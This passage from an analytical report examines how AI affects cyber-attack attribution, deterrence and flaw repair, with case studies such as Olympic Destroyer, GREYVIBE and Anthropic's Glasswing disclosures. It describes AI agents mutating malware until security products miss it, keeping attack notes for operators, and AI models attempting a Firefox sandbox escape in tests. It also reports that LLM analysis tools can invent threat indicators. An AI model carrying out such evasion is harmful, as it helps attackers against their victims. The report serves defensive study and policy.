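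For a shared indicator to help, the attacker must also have used the same file or server against more than one victim. AI makes it easy to prepare a different file for each target, and a hash from one victim then can't help the others block a future attack or find a past one. Giving each victim a separate server costs more, so addresses and domains are likely to stay useful longer than hashes in searches for past attacks.

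### The US information-sharing law

American companies that share indicators have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them some protection from legal liability. That protection is due to expire on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress has already let the law lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), and has since temporarily extended it in a government funding bill.

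Banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 by putting a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill. But *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff that has lasted more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

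Industry groups and federal officials have warned that companies may share less if the law lapses, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*. This seems plausible, especially for companies that have just been breached and have nervous lawyers. Even with the law in force, 17 of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a difficulty. Security vendors would probably keep sending indicators to their own customers, who pay for them. The greater risk is that victims stop telling anyone else what they found, or wait for legal advice while the attacker is still using the same server.

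## Can attackers still be identified, and does naming them deter?

Investigators can still identify many attackers, but AI is weakening some of the evidence they use. Investigators can link attacks that share programs and servers, which attackers reuse largely because replacing them takes money and work. If an AI model can write a new program for each victim, investigators will have fewer of these links to find. But attackers who use AI may leave new traces in the AI company's records or in the files their agents write.

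Identifying attackers doesn't necessarily deter them. The evidence on deterrence is thin, and much of it suggests that exposure interrupts attackers rather than stopping them for good.

### How investigators build a case

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three levels. Investigators first establish how the attackers got in and what they did. They then combine this with other information to build a profile of the attacker and test competing explanations. Finally, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because a log may show which flaw an attacker used but not who ordered the attack.

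Reused code can be strong evidence if few people have access to it. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's developers had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that weren't widely available. Code that many attackers use is much weaker evidence. Reused servers can also link attacks, and if a server was rented, investigators may find leads in the hosting company's registration records.

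Attackers' working hours and language hint at where they are. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers whose control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai but not at lunchtime, overnight or on weekends. The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang, and its developers had used computers with Spanish settings. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both kinds of clue.

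The data attackers look for can suggest their motive. Stolen credit card numbers point to criminals, while one spying operation searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

Attackers sometimes make mistakes that reveal who they are. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" through registration records to a man in Shanghai. The man's online photo album showed military hats and buildings, which helped the researcher locate the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

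Governments can also identify attackers using intelligence that doesn't depend on the malware. After foreign spies broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Evidence like this would be just as useful if an AI model had written all of the attackers' code.

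### Olympic Destroyer

Evidence from attackers' tools could mislead investigators long before AI. On February 9, 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some clues wrongly pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

The most striking clue was in the part of the malware that wiped files. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build them. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, reported that this header exactly matched one from earlier Lazarus malware. The file-wiping code was also similar. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, Kaspersky said it had found no other file with the same fingerprint.

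Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming tool. But the program referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when that tool came out, and its startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The attackers must have copied the header from Lazarus malware.

The researchers also found a version with a genuine header. Its timestamp was about 100 minutes after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang began, so the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the fake one.

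Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quotes Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky as saying at the time that attribution was "getting impossible", which was too pessimistic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses Russian military intelligence officers of the attack and names two who allegedly wrote parts of the malware. But the charges came 32 months after the attack, which would have been too late for a government that had to respond within days.

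AI could make such deception easier. A model can write comments in Korean or imitate code that a security company has published. The forger still has to make the servers, working hours and targets match the false identity, and a single inconsistency may expose the fake.

### Code without a history

AI also lets attackers avoid reusing code without imitating anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the operation's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Investigators who compare files from two of this spy's victims may find much less in common than before.

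Anthropic still linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence. It said the attacker's methods and targets, which included Ukrainian and European government bodies, were consistent with Russian state espionage. An attacker's choice of targets can help identify it even when its code is new.

Attackers' methods may also become less distinctive. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) suggests that if different groups adopt AI agents with the same abilities, the traces they leave may become more similar. Two groups that give the same agent a similar task could run similar commands in a similar order, which would make it harder to identify a group by its methods.

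Signs that an attacker used a particular AI agent narrow the list of suspects less when more of them use that agent. Suppose 20 groups are equally likely to have carried out an attack. If investigators find a private program that only two of the groups use, the chance that each of the two is responsible rises from 5% to 50%. If they instead find signs of an AI agent that 16 of the groups use, the chance for each of the 16 rises only to 6.25%.

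Many attackers had already given up distinctive tools. Anthropic reports that in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, the group it calls GTG-1002 wrote its own code mostly to connect public security tools to the model.

### Can investigators tell who wrote the code?

Programmers have habits, such as how they name variables and arrange their code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested whether a language model could identify a program's author among more than 500 C++ programmers, given one earlier sample of each programmer's code. Its method picked the right person 65% of the time, while random guessing would succeed less than 0.2% of the time.

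Investigators usually have a harder task because they may have no list of suspects that is sure to include the author. They also often recover only a compiled program, which lacks the programmer's comments and many other signs of style.

Attackers can also ask a model to disguise their coding style. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rewrite programs to evade software trained to recognize who wrote them. Keeping the rewritten programs working was a challenge. Both models are now very old, and newer ones should break fewer programs. An attacker who has a model write everything from scratch has even less personal style to hide.

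*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) argues that each model leaves recognizable structural patterns in the code it generates, and cites a system that told five models apart with over 95% accuracy. But far more than five models are in use. *AICD Bench* (2026) describes identifying individual models as increasingly impractical and proposes identifying families of related models instead.

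*Code Fingerprints* (2026) lists incident investigation among the uses of such methods. Knowing which model the attacker used would rarely identify the attacker, but it could show investigators which company to ask for records. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no company would have those records.

Investigators who use AI for attribution also need to be careful. *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that language models can invent threat claims and indicators that the malware doesn't support. Some of these errors might only waste an analyst's time, but an invented link to a foreign government could lead to a false accusation.

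### Does skill still point to a government?

Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Stuxnet used at least four zero-days, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some of the same machines for testing. Rid and Buchanan argue that these requirements drastically limited the number of possible attackers. Zero-days are now weaker evidence of a government because of AI, but uranium centrifuges are still hard to get, even for someone with AI.

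Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It cites a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that targeted about 50 organizations. The group's AI agents searched network equipment for flaws around the clock and reported more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates.

The students' operation may still have had government backing. One student had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, and the group collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. A clearer example of an attacker without government backing is a French-speaking hacktivist who hacked into at least 14 political and related organizations in Europe, apparently working alone.

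*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers broader data from Anthropic on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack methods, producing 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the user posed, including intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools.

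Skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

The number of techniques was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues say it stood out because its AI agent carried out many stages of the attack with little human help.

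The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. People who used other models or avoided detection may differ from them. The study treats each account as a separate attacker, although one person may have several.

The score measures how dangerous the AI-assisted activity was, not who was behind it. The study doesn't compare the skills of government hackers with those of criminals. It shows that an unskilled user's activity can be nearly as dangerous as a skilled user's, which fits Anthropic's claim about sophistication but doesn't test it.

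### What AI companies can see

A hacked organization normally sees only what happened on its own network. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see requests aimed at many organizations at once, the operators' cover story, and where they stepped in to approve Claude's work. Anthropic estimated that humans did only 10–20% of the work. Requests sometimes came several per second, too fast for anyone to be typing them by hand.

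Claude also kept detailed notes for the attackers on the services it found, the passwords it stole and how far each attack had progressed, so that operators could resume the work or hand it over. The Chinese-speaking group's agents saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions.

Such notes help investigators who obtain them, as Google and Unit 42 did when attackers accidentally exposed their own servers. Comments and other leftovers in the code can also help, although those in the criminal zero-day that Google found pointed to an AI model rather than a person.

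An AI company's records can also connect things that look unrelated to outsiders. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news websites to one account and a French advertising agency. It had earlier linked individual researchers to some of the accounts used to copy Claude.

Outsiders usually can't check conclusions about who carried out an attack. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, for example, doesn't set out the evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts criticized the lack of technical details that other companies could look for in their own data.

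The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that governments often base accusations on intelligence they won't share, which leaves people wondering how they reached their conclusions. When AI companies do the same, they may have good reasons, such as not teaching attackers how to avoid detection, but the public then has to trust them.

Attackers can also make the records misleading. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen API keys in a month-long campaign and switched between them. An investigator who looked only at the account names would have suspected the keys' real owners.

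### GREYVIBE

A group that attacked Ukraine shows how AI can both hide and expose an attacker. *GREYVIBE*, Hassan Nejad's 2026 report for the security company WithSecure, describes a campaign that began by August 2025. The group sent deceptive emails and set up fake adult-club websites that infected visitors with spyware. Some victims were Ukrainian soldiers.

WithSecure found strong signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and an image generator throughout its work. AI helped it create fake websites, write malware and generate commands to run on victims' computers. Hassan Nejad suggests this may have reduced the group's need to reuse old code that could identify it. WithSecure has found no definitive link to any group it already knew.

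But the attackers' use of AI probably also helped WithSecure watch them. The group had likely used a language model to develop LegionRelay, a program for controlling infected computers. Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed some functions of its control system, which let WithSecure follow the group's victims, tools and behavior for an extended period.

The operators' activity over several months matched working hours in Moscow. Their computers used Russian settings and Moscow time, and the control panels were in Russian. WithSecure also saw evidence that operators communicated in Russian and translated between Russian and Ukrainian. Any one of these clues could be fake, but faking all of them for months would take much more effort.

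This advantage may not last. Human programmers make similar mistakes, and better models may make fewer of them.

WithSecure is less sure who the attackers work for. It has high confidence that their activity serves Russian state interests, but only low-to-moderate confidence that the group includes current or former criminals. The group installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' computers and gave early test files names like "cuteuwu", neither of which is typical of an intelligence agency. The criminals might work for the Russian state, or they might be independent hackers who take on tasks for it.

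Attackers can be hard to identify even without AI. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how governments can hide their role by delegating attacks to outsiders. Investigators can also make mistakes when they identify attackers by their tools. WithSecure initially thought only GREYVIBE used a program called PhantomRelay, then found it in criminal attacks that seemed unrelated.

### What happens after exposure?

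Attackers often react quickly when researchers publish details of their operations. Rid and Buchanan report that Careto's operators shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report in February 2014. A year earlier, Mandiant had published a report linking the espionage group APT1 to a Chinese military unit. The activity described in that report stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication.

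These reactions don't necessarily show that naming attackers works. Two other operations, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after Kaspersky published reports that named neither a suspect nor a country. Their operators may have stopped because defenders now knew what to look for. They may also have started again with tools that nobody recognized. Another group, NetTraveler, moved its control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

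If attackers pause mainly to rebuild their tools, AI should shorten the pauses. If they pause because their government is embarrassed or wants to avoid a dispute, AI should have much less effect. APT1's tools and its ties to the military were exposed at the same time, so its case doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Indictments, sanctions and accusations

The best-known case for public pressure involves China. The United States charged the five military officers in May 2014. In September 2015, after reports that the US government was preparing sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply.

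The fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, so the charges may have had an effect. But China was also reorganizing its military at the time, and some groups may have become harder to detect. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage, and the Exchange break-ins of 2021 show that Chinese state-linked hacking continued.

The Russian cases are less encouraging. One of the six officers charged in 2020, Anatoliy Kovalev, had already been indicted by a US grand jury in 2018 over attacks on people and organizations involved in running the 2016 election. According to the later indictment, the group continued its attacks until at least October 2019, so the first charges didn't stop his colleagues. The indictment doesn't show that Kovalev himself ignored those charges, because the acts it attributes to him appear to date from 2017 and 2018.

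Sanctions have a similar record. In April 2021, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and blamed its foreign intelligence service for a major espionage campaign that used SolarWinds software. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the group responsible, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, was still spying on governments in 2026.

Supporters of these measures can reply that they are worthwhile even if they don't stop every attack. Failures are easy to see, but nobody can count the operations that a government called off or the programmers who turned down a job because they wanted to stay free to travel. Accusations also give allies grounds for sanctions and may prompt other researchers to look for more evidence.

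Critics can answer that an intelligence officer who stays in Russia has little to fear from an American court, and that spying is often too valuable for a government to give up. Accusations without consequences may even weaken deterrence. Rid and Buchanan warn that governments could stop fearing getting caught if they see that little happens afterwards.

There doesn't seem to be enough evidence to settle whether naming attackers deters them. A good test would compare accused groups, before and after the accusation, with similar groups that nobody had accused. But governments tend to accuse the groups that do the most damage, so a fair comparison would be hard to find.

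### When the chance of identification falls

In the replacement-cost model, the expected punishment is the chance of being identified and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Cheap tools can weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify, which lowers that chance, but they don't make a prison sentence shorter or a sanction easier to bear.

In the earlier example, an attacker with free replacements and an expected punishment of 2.5 per use waited for a roll of at least 3. That punishment could represent a 25% chance of being identified and losing 10. If AI halves the chance, the expected punishment falls to 1.25 and the attacker needs a roll of only 2 or more, so attacks become 25% more frequent. To make the attacker wait for a 3 again, governments would have to raise the punishment from 10 to more than 16 or find another way to identify the attacker.

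An officer protected by his own government may already face so little chance of punishment that AI barely changes it. States that fear sanctions may care more about being identified, although accusers can often identify a state without knowing which person carried out the attack. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argues that governments have become better at identifying attackers and have attributed much of the significant activity.

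AI lets students and lone hacktivists run attacks that used to require a team, but it doesn't give them a government's protection from extradition. Criminal charges may therefore deter them more than they deter professional spies, provided that investigators can identify them.

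## Can defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them?

Every exploit needs a flaw, so defenders could try to leave attackers with fewer flaws to use, rather than exposing exploits one at a time. AI helps defenders search for flaws, but so far defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them. Between May 22 and November 2, 2026, Anthropic sent open-source projects about 3,500 reports of suspected flaws and learned of about 530 new fixes.

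### Why finding more flaws may not be enough

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models flaws as a stock that new code keeps refilling. In a simplified version, U is the number of hidden flaws, which no defender has found, and B is the backlog of flaws that developers know about but haven't fixed. Each year new code adds n flaws, defenders discover d, and developers fix r:

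change in U = n − d

change in B = d − r

Adding these gives the change in the total number of unfixed flaws:

change in (U + B) = n − r

The discovery rate d cancels out of the total number of unfixed flaws, because finding a flaw only moves it from the hidden group to the backlog. Attackers can still use it until somebody fixes it. Faster discovery reduces the total only if developers would otherwise have run out of known flaws to fix.

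The table shows five invented cases. The program starts with 1,000 hidden flaws in the first four cases and 100,000 in the fifth. Each year, defenders find a fixed share of the flaws still hidden at the start of that year.

| Case | Share found per year | Most fixes per year | New flaws per year | Hidden after 5 years | Backlog after 5 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery | 5% | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
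| Fast discovery | 50% | 100 | 50 | 128 | 622 | 750 |
| Fast discovery and repair | 50% | 300 | 50 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| Fast discovery, more new flaws | 50% | 100 | 200 | 419 | 1,081 | 1,500 |
| Fast discovery and repair, 100,000 flaws | 50% | 300 | 50 | 3,222 | 95,528 | 98,750 |

Finding flaws ten times as fast reduces the total by only a quarter, because developers soon reach their limit of 100 fixes a year. If they can fix 300 a year, they remove almost 90% of the flaws. But if new code adds 200 flaws a year and developers can still fix only 100, the total grows. In the last case, five years of repair at full capacity removes just over 1% of the flaws.

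A large backlog can also make developers worse at choosing what to fix. In Faghani's model, dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones when reports arrive faster than the team can sort them.

### Are flaws dense or sparse?

Security researchers have long argued about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) traces the terms to the researcher Dan Geer. Each fix makes software noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security".

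The older evidence is mixed. Rescorla found that people kept discovering flaws in two web server programs at a roughly steady rate, which suggests a large supply of undiscovered flaws. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's original code became less common over 7.5 years. But the median flaw still survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code added more.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos prove that a single program can have infinitely many flaws. Their program writes a new module with five flaws every time it runs. But they designed it to do this, so the proof doesn't show how many flaws an ordinary browser has.

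The number of flaws attackers can find depends on the AI model they use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, later found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing the stronger Mythos Preview. Defenders who fix everything one model can find may therefore have more flaws to fix when a better model arrives.

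Epoch AI's Firefox attacks that autumn offer defenders some hope. All six came months after Mozilla's big round of fixes and depended on the same sandbox flaw, so there may have been few sandbox flaws that an attacker using GLM-5.3 could exploit.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, consider it an open question whether finding flaws eventually uses them up. They studied more than 300,000 public records of flaws from the past decade. In 2026, the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code became several times as frequent. We would expect both increases at first even if old flaws were about to run out, so they don't settle the question.

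### What defensive AI has found and fixed

The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Outsiders can't check most of those findings, but Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a running count of the flaws it finds there.

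Google and the US government have supported similar work. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws, was finding zero-days in real software in 2024, and Google announced 20 more flaws in August 2025. That October, Google said that its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. People reviewed each fix before Google submitted it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Each team built an automated system to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs. According to DARPA, the average cost per task was about $152. The systems also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

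The table separates suspected flaws, confirmed flaws and fixes. A dash means that there is no separate count for that stage.

| Effort | Suspected flaws | Confirmed flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source software (November 2026) | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 checked | 629 released |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 (spring 2026) | – | 271 | 271 released |
| Big Sleep (August 2025) | – | 20 | – |
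| CodeMender (October 2025) | – | – | 72 accepted by projects |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws (August 2025) | – | 54 | 43 written |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws (August 2025) | – | 18 | 11 written |

Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security companies confirmed 94.2% of the Glasswing findings they checked. The companies checked only a sixth of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first, so the rate for the rest may differ. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the developers don't intend to fix.

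### Counting the fixes

VulnCheck reports far fewer fixes. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 of Anthropic's findings against a 90-day disclosure deadline and counted only 27 patches by July 21. This is a poor measure of repair because he used a public list that Anthropic had not updated since May 22. VulnCheck had already counted the same 27 in June. Anthropic's separate dashboard showed 97 patches on the day the list came out.

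The delay in updating the list can fairly be criticized in itself. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that more than 150 findings had passed their deadline without Anthropic publishing anything new about them.

VulnCheck's and Anthropic's counts still differed in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" on the public list, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every released fix it knows of, whether or not the developers replied to its report. Anthropic's total rose by 208 between September and November.

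By Anthropic's count, flaws are being patched more slowly than it reports them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, of which 97 had been patched and 1,499 had not. By November 2 it had reported 5,087, of which 4,458 remained unpatched. Some of these reports are false alarms or only a few days old, but the backlog roughly tripled in just over five months.

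### Maintainers and their queues

AI can suggest a flaw in minutes, but the people who maintain the software still have to find out whether it is real. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* examines the 112 reports behind the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox. If checking each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100–250 an hour, checking alone would have cost $255–2,545 per accepted flaw. Some of the exploits in the AI tests cost a similar amount to build.

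The paper argues that defenders should therefore judge AI tools by how many accepted fixes they produce per hour of maintainers' time. Whoever finds a flaw should also confirm it, show how to trigger it and draft a patch before contacting the maintainers. Otherwise, finding flaws easily mostly creates unpaid work for other people.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that an "avalanche" of reports has overloaded all the key maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. The project had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

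The maintainers can't ignore these reports. The same scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The AI's severity ratings don't help much in choosing which reports to read first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

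Companies can move faster when they are fixing their own code. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its Claude Security tool launching. It attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to wait for volunteers. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to help open-source projects patch flaws, automate that work and redesign software to prevent whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). Credits can pay for AI to draft a patch, but a person still has to approve it.

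### Testing, updating and devices without updates

Developers still need to test a patch once they have written it. According to Anthropic, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Rushing can leave part of a flaw in place. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

The patch then has to reach everyone who uses the code, including other software projects that have copied it. Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, had fixed a flaw in curl's library in its two newest branches but not in two older releases (Debian, *CVE-2026-18924*). Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, describes a flaw in a shared compression library that attackers were already exploiting. Updating Node.js doesn't protect the other programs that use the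 library.

Users add further delay. In companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. AI may help companies test updates faster, but somebody still has to accept the risk that an update will break something important.

Some devices never get patches because their makers no longer support them. In the first half of 2026, the US cybersecurity agency issued a directive about the risk from unsupported devices at the edge of networks, such as old routers. Finding a new flaw in such a device mostly helps attackers unless the owner can replace the device or disconnect it from the internet.

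### How a patch helps attackers

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, as in the PaperCut campaign. It can also lead people to flaws it doesn't fix. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new fixes, people using AI immediately search for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and for anything the fixes missed.

Developers usually prepare patches in private, within the customary 90 days after a flaw is reported. If they finish early, the finder commonly waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. That wait protects users less if an AI agent can work out the details from the patch on the day it is released.

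The risk that somebody else finds the flaw during the 90 days used to be small. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secret zero-days each year, which implies a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 13%. Secrets can also leak, as the PHP2Shell fix did, and even a rumor may be enough for an AI agent to find the flaw.

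A shorter secret period reduces these risks but gives developers less time to write and test a good patch. It also does little for users who take months to install updates. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the developer Anil Madhavapeddy also calls for faster patching and releases.

Since October 26, curl has handled all low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start. The project hopes that outsiders will help check reports and fixes before each release. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws but thinks the project can't avoid this. The policy depends on maintainers recognizing the dangerous flaws, but a flaw that seems minor by itself may be useful in an exploit chain.

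On average, AI doesn't yet seem to have made attackers or defenders much faster. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, despite cases such as PaperCut, or in the time from report to fix.

### Memory-safe languages

Defenders can also prevent flaws instead of finding them one by one. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI-driven discovery of flaws and found the best evidence for established secure design practices. The responses that rely on language models had been measured least.

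Many serious flaws are memory errors. The one Anthropic found in curl was a "use-after-free", in which a program releases memory but later uses it as if the old contents were still there. In curl's case, a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and trick the program into running it. Of the 95 public vulnerability records Anthropic's dashboard listed in early November, 65 were for this or a similar kind of memory error.

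Curl is written in C, which makes such errors easy to introduce. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them, either by rejecting the faulty code when it is compiled or by stopping the program before it accesses the wrong memory. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented the curl flaw.

He still won't rewrite curl in Rust. Curl has taken almost thirty years to develop, and a rewrite would be slow and introduce new mistakes. The current team aren't Rust experts, and curl runs on more kinds of computer than Rust does. Instead, the team is replacing many of the internal pointers that cause these errors with identifiers that the program looks up when it needs them. This makes curl slightly slower but safer when a programmer makes a mistake.

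Google took an approach that required less work for Android, focusing on writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. According to Google, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In 2025 it reported that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code, and that changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review.

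In terms of the stock-and-flow model, Google reduced n, the number of new flaws, while developers kept fixing old ones. This works best if old code becomes safer with age. The recent rise in reports of severe, decade-old flaws suggests that some old code was less safe than it seemed, so projects may eventually have to rewrite the riskiest parts of it too.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent other kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The flaw came from a faulty check, which a programmer could write in any language. Rust programs can also contain sections that the compiler checks less strictly, or call code written in C. One of the use-after-free errors on Anthropic's dashboard appears in a Rust file.

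### Isolation

Isolation, such as a browser's sandbox, limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. But isolation software can have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two in Wasmtime, which runs untrusted code. Anthropic's list includes one in Firecracker, which separates virtual machines that share a computer. Isolation still leaves defenders with much less code to protect than if every application had to be free of flaws.

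A single design change can make many flaws less useful. Firefox's developers had "frozen" some of the shared templates from which the browser's privileged code builds objects, so other code could no longer alter them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that AI models trying to escape the sandbox repeatedly attempted to alter these templates, and that the change blocked them.

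Faghani also compares isolation with faster repair in a simulated network of 260 systems. Faster repair did better in the paper's table of results. Systemic risk was 0.657 when repair capacity doubled and 0.828 when connections between systems became 60% weaker. It was lowest, at 0.623, with both. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that isolating systems can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair alone. The numbers depend on assumed settings, so they don't show which a real company should buy first.

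### Formal proof

Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it.

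At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, so developers have mostly used such proofs for small, critical programs. AI could greatly reduce this work, because a model can try many proofs and a simple program can reject any that contain a mistake. People would still have to decide what the specification should say. The seL4 proof also depended on the hardware working correctly, so an attack on a hardware flaw could still succeed.

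## What can defenders make costly instead?

Memory-safe code and faster patching leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, but an attacker with a good AI model may still find one. AI can also write new malware and help set up new accounts. It can't give a month-old company a year of business records or persuade a bank to process payments for a fraud, so some defenses try to make attackers use up or risk assets like an established business history or access to payment processing.

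The replacement-cost model suggests where such defenses could work. An attacker uses a tool when:

s > w·c·(P − S) + f

If a replacement costs almost nothing, c is close to zero and so is the first term on the right. The attacker then uses the tool whenever the gain, s, exceeds the expected punishment, f. Defenders can raise f by catching attackers, or reduce s by making break-ins yield little. They can also raise c again for attackers who depend on a company's AI model by making access to that model hard to replace.

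### Banning people instead of accounts

An AI company that bans an account blocks one login. If it knows who is behind the account, it can also refuse that person or company the next time they apply. The attacker then needs another person to apply, who is harder to find than another email address. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. It also suggests asking users what they want a model for, so that the company can check whether their later requests fit.

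Anthropic and OpenAI do this for cybersecurity. Their filters block many security requests from ordinary users but let verified professionals make them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

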